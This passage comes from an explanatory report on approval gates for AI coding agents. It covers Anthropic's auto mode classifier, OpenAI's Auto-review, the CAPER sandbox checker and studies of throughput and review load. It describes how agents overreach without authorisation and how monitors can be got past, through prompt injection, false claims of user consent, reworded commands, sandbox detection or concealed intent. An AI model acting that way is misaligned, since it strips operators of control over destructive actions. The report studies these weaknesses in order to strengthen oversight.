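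If the agent corrects a single line after the engineer has approved the script, the hashes no longer match and the adapter blocks the run. An agent that skips the gate has no password to use. Keeping passwords from the agent is hard with ordinary coding tools, because they typically run commands in a terminal where the agent can reach the user's own credentials.

The design cannot verify that the engineer made the right decision. It also does not detect changes made to the live database since the rehearsal, so the retailer would need to add a check that compares the database's current state with the state the engineer saw.

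Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on 271,035 records of past work and 999 artificial plans, but not in a live system. The validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every plan with a missing, wrong or incomplete gate. They also estimated how many reviews a company could avoid by reusing earlier decisions for identical cases or by applying narrow rules. For changes to code, reuse and a rule for documentation avoided 8.5 per cent of reviews, and about 1 per cent of the resulting decisions differed from the human reviewer's. For translations, the system avoided 25 per cent of reviews, but about 42 per cent of its decisions differed. The main benefit is therefore more dependable approval, and the saving in human time is small where the decisions were reliable.

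### Working while the answer is pending

While the engineer reviews the request, the agent can keep working in its sandbox as if the engineer had approved it. Processors have long used the same technique, called speculative execution. They predict which instructions will come next, start on them early, and discard the results if the prediction was wrong.

*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents. While the agent waits for a slow response, a faster model guesses it, and the agent starts the next step based on that guess. When the real response arrives, the agent keeps the early work if the guess was right; otherwise, it discards the work and continues from the real response. In chess games between two AI players, three guesses per move included the actual move 54.7 per cent of the time and cut playing time by 19.5 per cent. Because the method looks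 only one step ahead, it can save at most half the total time.

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs an agent's tool calls before the agent makes them. One model predicts the next calls and another predicts their results, which lets the system plan several steps ahead. The system runs each predicted call in a private copy of the workspace and records which files the call reads. When the agent makes that call, the system checks that the request matches, that those files have not changed, that the result is complete and that its effects still apply. It then releases results in the original order. The agent worked 1.31 times as fast on 100 software repair tasks, 1.35 times as fast on 28 terminal tasks and 1.27 times as fast on 18 very long coding sessions. An audit of 4,010 checks found no case where the system had accepted a wrong result.

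In *AOSPEC*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that 17 per cent of tool calls took up 97 per cent of the time spent on tools, so they concentrated on the slowest calls. Their system cut mean completion time by 11.8 to 32.5 per cent, with larger savings for faster models. At one intermediate model speed, it shortened the slowest 1 per cent of runs by 42.8 per cent. They obtained these figures by replaying recorded runs, not by running agents live.

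All of these gains come from hiding the delays of slow tools and slow models. Ye and colleagues count a human reply as another slow response in their theory, but their experiments do not include waits for approval. These waits should be easier to hide because they are long and the answer is usually predictable. Always guessing "yes" would be right for 97 per cent of Claude Code's single-action prompts, a far higher rate than any model achieved when guessing chess moves.

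The agent in the earlier example waits 5 minutes at each of 12 gates, so it loses 60 minutes if it stops every time. If it works through every wait and reviewers refuse 3 per cent of requests, it can expect to discard 12 × 5 × 0.03, or 1.8 minutes of work. If the last gate comes at the very end, the agent has nothing left to do during that wait, so the whole task takes about 67 minutes instead of 120. This leaves out the time needed to redo whatever the reviewers refused, which the agent would spend in either case.

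The saving depends heavily on the refusal rate. If reviewers refused 39 per cent of requests, as they do with plans, the agent would discard 23.4 minutes of work. Working ahead wastes the least time at gates where reviewers almost always approve, which are often the ones an operator should remove. It still helps at a gate with many refusals, because an agent that works through a 5-minute wait there loses about 2 minutes on average instead of 5.

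The faster an agent works, the more approvals it has to assume in advance. If it needs only 30 seconds between gates, it reaches the second gate long before the reviewer answers the first request, and it can continue only by assuming that both answers will be yes. Even at a 97 per cent approval rate, the chance that a reviewer accepts all 12 requests is only 69 per cent if the decisions are independent. An early refusal could undo nearly everything the agent has done since. Working ahead shortens the wait for one task, but the reviewer still has just as much to read, so one person cannot supervise more agents.

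The method also works only if later steps do not depend on the result of the step awaiting approval. The retailer's agent can adapt the website to the new layout because the rehearsal copy already has that layout. An agent that needs to email a supplier for a price cannot get an answer until someone approves the email. Until then, it can at most prepare for several possible answers.

The provisional work must also be reversible. Ye and colleagues require that early steps have no outside effects that the system cannot roll back, and Yu and colleagues make the agent wait its turn before any irreversible step. During the wait, the retailer's agent may prepare the emails about merged accounts but must not send them. It must also track which work depends on the pending answer, so that a refusal removes all of that work and nothing else. By morning, eight hours of provisional work may depend on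 the engineer's answer, which gives the engineer a reason to approve a migration that should be refused.

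## The case for letting software approve most actions

The agent waits overnight only because a person has to answer its request. If a program can answer each request in 4 seconds, the 12 gates in the earlier example add 48 seconds to the task instead of an hour, and the fast agent finishes in under 7 minutes instead of 66. The program also works at night, and because each request can go to a separate copy of the reviewing model, 20 agents can get answers at the same time.

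Anthropic and OpenAI have both built automated approval of this kind into their coding agents. They argue that it saves time and, more boldly, that a model catches more dangerous actions than a user who has already clicked "approve" dozens of times that day. Most of the evidence for the second claim comes from the two companies themselves.

### How auto mode reaches a decision

Anthropic published its account of auto mode in March 2026. Suppose the retailer's agent uses auto mode for the migration. The agent first reads the files that describe the old database. It can do this immediately because the reading tools are on a fixed list of safe tools. Users can add their own standing permissions, but auto mode suspends any that would let the agent run arbitrary programs, such as a permission for every command that begins with "python".

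The agent then writes the migration script in the project folder. Edits there also skip the check, although Anthropic's current documentation lists certain protected locations as exceptions.

When the agent tries to run the script, auto mode sends the command to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks actions. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, under an instruction to block if in doubt. If the answer is yes, the command runs. If the answer is no, the classifier receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and this slower answer is final.

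Suppose the agent tries to run the script on the live database before anyone has authorised it. Auto mode blocks production migrations by default. It gives the agent a reason and an instruction to find a safer path rather than work around the block, so the agent might rehearse on a copy instead. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode hands the decision to a person. In March, Anthropic ended unattended runs that reached either limit. Under the current documentation, the agent keeps working, but the blocked action does not run.

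The classifier treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. A request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of the code) does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them. Users can lift a block by approving the action in the conversation, but they have to name what makes it dangerous. Permission to "force-push", which overwrites a project's shared history, has no effect unless the user names the branch. By the same standard, the retailer's engineer would have to name the script and the live database.

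To judge what the user authorised, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. An agent could otherwise win approval by falsely claiming that the user had already agreed. A web page could also contain hidden instructions that hijack the agent, an attack called prompt injection, and these might mislead the classifier too. Without the explanations and file contents, the classifier cannot determine whether an agent that cancels a job by its number looked the number up or invented it. But when Anthropic tried including them, the classifier did worse on dangerous actions. A version that received only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

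### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions that Claude Code had taken for its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

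The reasoning check removes about 95 per cent of the false blocks, but it also lets through dangerous actions that the fast filter had stopped. Anthropic accepts this trade-off because it wants the agent to work without interruption. An operator could reasonably choose differently for a few commands. If the retailer used only the fast filter for commands that touch the live database, the filter would block about one harmless command in 12, which is tolerable if the agent runs only a few such commands a day.

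In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. For example, it may accept a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to force-push, even though the request doesn't mention force-pushing. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The user would seldom misread the request this way, since the person who gave an instruction usually knows what it was meant to cover.

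The 17 per cent figure is rough because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9 to 30 per cent. The cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. It did so after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic reported in August that the miss rate on Apollo's attacks had fallen from 12 to 7 per cent, but warned against treating this as the miss rate in ordinary use.

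### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex works freely inside its sandbox, and only requests to leave it go to the reviewer, a separate Codex agent whose only job is to allow or deny them. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer is separate because an agent trying to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval check as another obstacle.

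In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. It therefore interrupted users 3 times instead of 720, which is consistent with OpenAI's broader estimate that Codex stops for a person roughly 200 times less often under Auto-review.

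The snapshot measures interruptions but does not show whether the 7 denied requests, or any of the 713 approved ones, were dangerous. To test protection, Trębacz and colleagues used mostly artificial cases. The reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of synthetic overreaching actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3 per cent of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate drops to 90.2 per cent when attempts to delete or tamper with data are included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the missed cases not serious enough to block.

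They also ran the reviewer on real requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1 per cent of them. If all those requests were harmless, the false-block rate is 0.9 per cent. It could be lower, because users sometimes approve dangerous requests, which the reviewer would be right to deny.

OpenAI's 90.3 per cent can't be compared with the 83 per cent that auto mode caught, because the two tests are too different. Anthropic's classifier caught 94.3 per cent of the artificial data leaks but 83 per cent of the real overreaching actions, so a gate tested only on artificial cases may look better than it is.

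The two gates also receive different information. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and the output of its tools, and can look things up but not change them. This should help it judge unusual cases, but it also gives attackers more text through which to influence it. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated attackers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

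The reviewer never examines what happens inside the sandbox. If the engineer keeps the only copy of last year's price list in a folder where the agent may write, the agent can delete it without review. The protection from auto-review therefore depends on where the sandbox's boundary is set, and somebody has to set it before the work starts.

### Judging a command by what it does

Auto mode decides whether to approve a command without running it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a command's text often does not reveal its effects. For instance, "make clean" runs whatever instructions the project's Makefile gives for it, so it may delete temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another.

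Their system, CAPER, runs the command first and decides afterwards:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works, and then runs the command there with the network switched off.
2. A program records everything the command does and condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, and any passwords or other secrets the command read.
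3. A model compares the report with the user's request.
4. If the model allows the command, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If it blocks the command, the system restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

One of their cases resembles the retailer's. A user asks the agent to run "make migrate", which converts a database but also deletes three of its tables. Auto mode allowed the command. CAPER's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command because it would delete data that had no backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

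Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on 682 tasks from SABER, a set of legitimate programming requests that do harm if an agent carries them out naively. Compared with running the agent without any approval, CAPER cut the share of tasks that ended in harm from 19.7 to 6.7 per cent, but it also cut the share completed without harm from 57.4 to 48.6 per cent. The agent declined or paused to ask in 19.1 per cent of tasks, up from 9.1. In about 26 per cent, up from 14, it did no harm but failed to complete the task without declining or asking.

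Ordinary work contains far fewer traps than SABER, so it should lose fewer completions. A second test by Wu and colleagues supports this. They built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly damages a file, and gave each a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. CAPER blocked the harmful command in 84.3 per cent of the dangerous tasks and only one of the 102 twins. The same model blocked 61.8 per cent of the twins both when it had no report of effects and when it had to predict them from the command and the files involved. Predicting the effects kept harm as rare as CAPER did, so observing them helps mainly by letting harmless work through.

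Auto mode ended with harm in 62.7 per cent of these 102 dangerous tasks, compared with 7.8 per cent for CAPER. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the result may differ with Anthropic's own model. They also tested a system that shows the agent what its command changed and relies on the agent to undo any damage. That system ended with harm in 35.3 per cent of the tasks, which is evidence for having a separate model decide before the changes become final.

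CAPER cannot try out an action and then undo it if the effects reach outside the container. It could restore the database in the migration case because that database was a file, but the retailer's live database runs on a server that customers are using. CAPER could therefore screen the rehearsal, but not the live run or the emails to customers. It also observes only one run, so a program that detects the sandbox or delays its damage could pass.

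### People compared with the classifier

A miss rate of 17 per cent looks better when compared with how people perform. Anthropic had an outside research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. At one point in each session, the text of a clearly dangerous command replaced that of an ordinary permission prompt. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed.

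The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had refused. The testers also did worse as prompts accumulated, while the classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

The testers would also have added little as a second check. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 5 per cent. Together, the testers and the classifier would have caught 89.6 per cent, barely more than the classifier alone.

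The gap is too wide for ordinary error to explain, but the study probably exaggerates it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and less reason to know which commands were out of place. Every planted command was also clearly dangerous, and the classifier is weakest when an action is clearly dangerous but it is unclear whether the user consented to it. Anthropic, which sells the product, designed the comparison and gives no false-block rate for either side. The experiment is good evidence that people who click through a stream of prompts offer little protection, but much weaker evidence about an engineer who reviews one migration a week.

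Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm scoring 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

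This comparison has a selection problem because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode and 20 in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent even though the modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic does not say how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

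### False blocks and misses over a long run

An agent that works for hours may take thousands of actions, so small error rates add up. At a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, 1,000 harmless actions produce about 4 blocks. If any block ended the run, only about 2 in 100 such runs would finish. The gate is usable because the agent can recover from a block. Anthropic says a false block usually leads to a single retry, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials it receives.

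The rate also determines how soon a person has to step in during auto mode. At 0.4 per cent, a run of harmless actions reaches the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions, compared with about 235 with the fast filter alone. False blocks will cluster, because they often arise when the classifier lacks some fact about the company's systems. If the retailer's test database is named like a live database, the agent could hit three blocks in a row within minutes.

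Misses add up too. A gate that misses 17 per cent of dangerous attempts has only a 39 per cent chance (0.83⁵) of catching all of five independent attempts. At OpenAI's catch rate of 90.3 per cent, the chance is 60 per cent. Real attempts are seldom independent. For example, a classifier that mistakes one remark for permission may let through every action the remark seems to cover. If its errors were perfectly linked, a gate with a 17 per cent miss rate would catch all five attempts 83 per cent of the time and miss all five the other 17 per cent.

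Letting the agent continue after a block makes false blocks less disruptive, but it also gives a dangerous action more chances to be approved. If an agent keeps proposing variations of the same harmful command, and each has an independent 17 per cent chance of passing, there is a 43 per cent chance that one passes before the third block in a row. Both companies therefore instruct the agent not to pursue the same result by another route, and Auto-review also interrupts the agent after 10 denials in its last 50 reviews.

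The amount of damage depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 100,000 actions auto mode blocks 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. The other 17 dangerous actions go ahead, and roughly five blocks in six are false alarms. Auto mode lists recent blocks so that the user can approve a retry. Reviewing about 480 blocks is far less work than reviewing 100,000 actions, but users who find that most blocks are mistakes may start approving retries by reflex too.

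### What the checks cost to run

CAPER's model takes a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, and the sandbox adds about half a second for each command it allows and 1.5 seconds for each one it blocks. With about ten checks per task, the total delay is about 40 seconds. Checking also raises the model charges from $0.006 to $0.019 per task. It costs about two and a half times as much as doing the work, partly because Wu and colleagues used a very cheap agent. The total is still far less than the $3 the retailer pays for two minutes of its engineer's time.

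Amdahl's law also applies to automated gates. If the fast agent runs 100 commands in its 6 minutes of work and each waits 3.7 seconds for a check, the task takes about twice as long. Exempting reads and edits inside the project therefore saves auto mode a lot of time. Fixed rules are faster still. Wu and colleagues also tested CARE, a checker that applies rules and calls a model only when the rules are inconclusive. It added almost no time or expense, but harm still occurred in 15 per cent of the SABER tasks, and safe completions fell to 47.9 per cent, slightly fewer than with CAPER.

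Putting a cheap model in front of an expensive one saves less money than it first appears to. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, Li (2026) tested a small, fast model that released clearly harmless requests and passed the other 65.6 per cent to a larger reviewer. This appeared to save 23.9 per cent, but the saving fell to 4.3 per cent once Li counted the small model's own charges. A more cautious setting cost more than using the larger reviewer alone. The small model did save time, because more than a third of the requests got an answer in about 0.3 seconds instead of several. Anthropic's two checks avoid some of the extra cost because the reasoning check reuses nearly all the fast filter's processing.

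The checks still cost money. Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for them in August 2026, but customers who pay by use are still billed for separate classifier calls. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reports that Auto-review accounted for far more turns than the models the user had chosen. This is a single anecdote about turns, not spending. For such cases, OpenAI advises widening the sandbox to include common safe work, with narrow permissions for particular folders and commands, so that fewer routine requests reach the reviewer.

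### Where the developers still want a person

Anthropic says in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and it still advises human review of high-stakes changes. OpenAI says that Auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee". Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review should not count as protection against a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions, since such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

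The placement rule gives a rough estimate of when human review is still worth the delay. In the earlier example, one migration in a thousand would go badly wrong and cost $50,000. A gate that misses 17 per cent of the bad ones leaves an expected loss of $8.50 per migration. An engineer who catches 80 per cent of what remains saves $6.80, slightly less than the $8 the review costs. The review would be worthwhile if the true miss rate were 30 per cent, which the 52 cases do not rule out, because it would then save $12. It would also be worthwhile at 17 per cent if a bad migration cost more than about $59,000. But if the engineer were no better at spotting the classifier's misses than the paid testers were, the review would save only 44 cents. With numbers this uncertain, the size of the possible loss is the safest guide, and for a live customer database it favours keeping the engineer.

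An instruction in the conversation is not enough to keep a person at that one step. If the engineer writes "wait until I review before deploying", auto mode's classifier treats this as a reason to block deployment. But the classifier rereads the conversation at every check, and in a long session the software may condense the early messages and lose the instruction. Anthropic recommends fixed rules for any restriction that must hold. One kind of rule blocks a command, and another always prompts a person for approval. But these rules match the text of a command, so an agent may get past them by writing the same command differently.

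Anthropic also notes that any probabilistic defence will sometimes fail, and says it has put most of its engineering effort into limiting what an agent can reach. For the retailer, that means letting auto mode approve the many commands in the rehearsal and keeping the live database password where the agent cannot get it.

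## How much speed and output approval costs in practice

The earlier examples used assumed waits, such as 5 minutes at each of 12 gates. Measurements of real work suggest that human approval reduces output, but by much less than you would expect from the number of interruptions. None of these measurements comes from an experiment that assigned some developers to human gates and others to none, so each result could have other explanations.

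### Fewer stops and more pull requests

Trębacz and colleagues report the largest figure, a 200-fold drop in stops for Codex under Auto-review. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports a smaller change for Anthropic's Claude, which works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

The number of interruptions is a poor guide to speed because, after the first large cut, further cuts save little time. The agent in the earlier example takes 120 minutes to do 60 minutes of work. Cutting its stops to a ninth reduces the total to 67 minutes, and cutting them to a two-hundredth reduces it only to just over 60.

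Fewer stops may not produce more finished work. An uninterrupted agent can spend a whole night on the wrong approach, and a user who did other work during the waits gains less when those waits disappear. OpenAI monitors the latency that Auto-review adds. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review is slower than giving Codex full access, but they give no figures for the added latency or for completed tasks.

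Anthropic says that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes). If auto mode caused the whole difference, a pull request that used to take 10 hours now takes 8, so waiting for approval had taken about a fifth of the time.

That estimate could be too high, because the people who chose auto mode may already have been more productive. Anthropic does not say whether it compared them with colleagues or with their own earlier output. At the software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), early adopters of AI tools were nearly two standard deviations ahead of everyone else before they adopted them. Simply comparing the two groups would have attributed that lead to the tools.

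The estimate could also be too low, because many users without auto mode were not approving every command either. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed the permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A comparison with people who did approve every command might show a larger gain. Nobody has published the data needed to say which error is bigger.

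Vorwerck's interviews with customers give some idea of where the gain comes from. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually runs three or four sessions in parallel. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. With manual approval, it would probably have stopped at the first prompt after he went to bed. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, works in bursts of about 20 minutes and wants fewer pauses.

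Both men still keep some human approval steps. Zhou checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out, and Kunsman verifies each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their experience may not be typical, but it suggests that a team can keep its most important approval steps and still feel much faster.

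### What happened when one company doubled its output

A pull request usually has to pass another check before its code joins the shared version. A study by He and colleagues shows what happened at that check when the number of pull requests rose sharply at a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

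By the end, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. AI may not have caused all of that increase, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46.

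This design is much stronger than Anthropic's comparison, because a developer who was always fast cannot distort it. But it is not a randomised trial, and the size of the gain depends on the method. Two alternative methods put the average effect of adoption at roughly 14 to 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also regard the company as close to a best case, because it did not limit spending on commercial AI tools.

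The effect on reviewers is clearer:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People who review, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewer checked | 19% | 84% |

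The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. The company kept up mainly by letting software review more of the code and by letting more changes through without human review.

By a rough estimate from these figures, keeping the old standard would have cut the company's final output by almost half. The number of pull requests with a human comment grew about 1.7 times (3.1 × 21/39). If reviewers could not have commented on any more than that, and the company had insisted on comments for 39 per cent of pull requests, its total output could have grown only 1.7 times instead of 3.1. The true loss would probably have been smaller, because reviewers might have written more comments if the company had required them, and some who approved without comment may have read the code carefully.

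Review also became slower where people still did it thoroughly. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The same threshold for all pull requests peaked near 66 hours and then fell, only because more of them skipped thorough review. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to completion than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

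### Whether quality suffered

The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly, which suggests that lighter review did not let many more faults through. The share that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. When developers followed up their own changes, the ratio of bug fixes to new features was no higher after AI-written changes than after other changes.

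This is reasonable evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not much evidence about slower damage, because the study has no data on outages, security flaws or how hard the code will be to maintain. If the retailer's migration script dropped its customers' marketing requests, nobody would reverse the change until the complaints arrived weeks later. Developers also made an estimated 1.4 times as many reversals, and the share of reversals fell only because they made 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

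Human review of code also appears to be getting less thorough elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all types of pull request, including those with no sign of AI use. But people still reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent before they had agents to run to below 30 per cent afterwards.

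The gap between writing code and releasing it is larger. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. At the upper figure, developers did more than twice as much coding for each release. Some of that extra work may have been waiting for review or testing, but teams may also have put more changes into each release, kept to a fixed release schedule, or written code that users didn't need. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from human approval.

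### Comparing approval with escalation

*The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) has the most direct comparison of human approval with lighter oversight. This Stanford Digital Economy Lab study covers 51 company deployments in programming and many other kinds of work. The median productivity gain was 30 per cent where a person approved every output. It was 71 per cent where the AI handled at least 80 per cent of the work alone and people reviewed only exceptions or a small sample.

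The study cannot show that requiring approval reduces a company's possible gain by more than half, because it included only successful projects and relied mainly on what executives and project leaders reported in interviews. A company that loosened its oversight, suffered a serious failure and shut the system down would not be in the sample, so the results make light oversight look better than it is.

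The companies also used approval for different work. Pereira and colleagues say that escalation was typical for high-volume tasks where mistakes are recoverable, while approval was typical for regulated or high-stakes work. That is roughly how an operator would place gates when asking for approval only at irreversible steps. The two groups could therefore have different gains even if approval took no time at all. The averages for individual business functions show how much the type of work matters:

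| Function | Usual oversight | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| IT operations | Escalation | 90% |
| Field service | Approval of every output | 80% |
| Customer support | Escalation | 71% |
| Clinical documentation | Approval of every output | 66% |
| Coding | Continuous collaboration | 54% |
| Claims processing | Escalation | 50% |

Field service and clinical documentation did better than claims processing, even though a person approved every output. In one field-service deployment, agents cut the time to collect technical data about a customer's fault from more than 40 hours to less than one. Even if an engineer spent half an hour checking the result, the company would still save most of a working week.

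Another problem is that a deployment counts as escalation only if the AI already handles at least 80 per cent of the work alone, which is possible only where the AI performs well. If it got half of the insurance claims wrong, the insurer would have to keep approving each one, and the deployment would be counted in the group with lower gains. Poor performance would then have caused the need for approval, rather than resulted from it.

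The size of the gap is also unclear, because companies measured their gains in different ways, including hours saved and support requests closed without staff. Suppose both groups started at the same level. If the two medians refer to output per hour, the escalation group now produces about 1.3 times as much per hour as the approval group. If they refer to time saved per task, it works about 2.4 times as fast. The study shows that companies can gain a lot under either arrangement, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much approval reduces speed or output.

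### When a gate saves time

Gates can also make an agent faster. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tests an automated gate that keeps an agent from doing steps in the wrong order. The agent works through a simulated purchasing project with 10 or 15 steps, some of which depend on others. The user asks for steps too early, cancels one midway, and mentions finished steps again without wanting them redone. The gate is a program that tracks which steps are done, blocked or cancelled, shows the agent how this affects each request, and refuses any action that breaks the rules.

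With the gate, the average time for a project fell from 113 to 60 seconds for 10 steps and from 139 to 60 seconds for 15. The size of that reduction is unreliable because server load varied between runs. In another version, the program gave the agent the same instructions but refused nothing. Those projects took 92 and 90 seconds respectively, although the agent processed almost exactly as much text as with the gate. Zhang and colleagues therefore rely only on the ranking, in which both versions were faster than the agent alone.

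The time saved probably comes from the instructions, not the refusals. Every project had the same 44 scripted user messages, so preventing a mistake could not end a project much sooner. An agent told that a step was already done gave a shorter reply. Because the agent rereads the whole conversation at every turn, shorter replies also made every later turn faster.

The gate's larger benefit was accuracy. When the plan stated that each step should happen only once, the agent completed 38 per cent of the 10-step projects without error when it had no gate and 98 per cent when it had one. If a failed project had to start again, the agent would need an average of 2.6 attempts to get one right without the gate and 1.02 with it, so a gate that doubled the time of each attempt would still save time overall. This is a good reason to measure the time to a correct result, which none of the usage figures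 from Anthropic or OpenAI measure.

The benefit depends on the gate interpreting the request correctly. When Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the user's requests, the gated agent's success rate fell from 100 to 78 per cent in a set of 15-step projects, because the gate sometimes confused one step with another and reported unfinished work to the agent as done. The agent alone still did worse, at 50 per cent. The experiment involved no human reviewers, so its evidence that a gate's benefits can outweigh its overhead applies only to automated gates.

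Older research on ordinary software is less favourable to human approval. DORA, a research programme that surveys software teams, studied changes that needed approval from someone outside the team, such as a manager or review board. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim report that teams with such approvals delivered software more slowly, and that their changes did not fail less often.

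The result is a correlation from surveys, so it may partly reflect companies that required approval because their systems were already fragile. It also concerns reviewers who may know little about the change they are approving. The book recommends review by colleagues within the team, which is closer to asking the retailer's database engineer to check the migration. Requiring human approval for an agent's actions can likewise slow the work without making it safer if the approver cannot judge those actions.

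### The costs that remain unmeasured

These data measure lost throughput better than they measure the other three drawbacks of gates. Anthropic's 25 per cent is a rough estimate of the output lost to routine permission prompts, and the study by He and colleagues shows how review of finished code limits output when the number of changes triples. Both count pull requests, which vary greatly in value.

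How long agents wait for approval is still largely unknown. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how long a person typically takes to answer a permission prompt, and the earlier arithmetic depends on that number most. The review times in He and colleagues' study can't replace it because they also include the time authors spend making corrections. The evidence on parallel work is only anecdotal, such as Zhou's three or four sessions. Nobody has reported how many agents one person could supervise before and after an approval policy changed.

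A randomised trial could directly measure how much approval slows work and reduces output. A company could randomly assign similar tasks to manual approval, approval only at irreversible steps, or an automated gate, then record the time until each result was correct, including any repairs over the following months. The trial would need to include work such as payments and messages to customers, because almost all of the detailed data come from programming, where most mistakes are easy to undo.

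Even that trial would miss tasks that nobody assigns because the gates make them impractical. Under manual approval, Zhou would have had little reason to start his overnight research, so it would be absent from the data instead of appearing as a slow pull request. Measuring that loss requires giving agents the same tasks with and without the restrictions and comparing how many they complete.

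## Which tasks agents fail or cannot attempt under restrictions

A restriction can slow a task down or make it impossible. If the engineer takes eight hours to approve the retailer's migration, the agent finishes late, but if a rule bars the agent from the live database, it can't finish at all. Approval gates normally delay tasks and fixed rules normally prevent them. However, a long enough delay can also make a task fail, and a fixed rule may only delay a task if someone has the authority to grant an exception.

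### Four kinds of infeasible task

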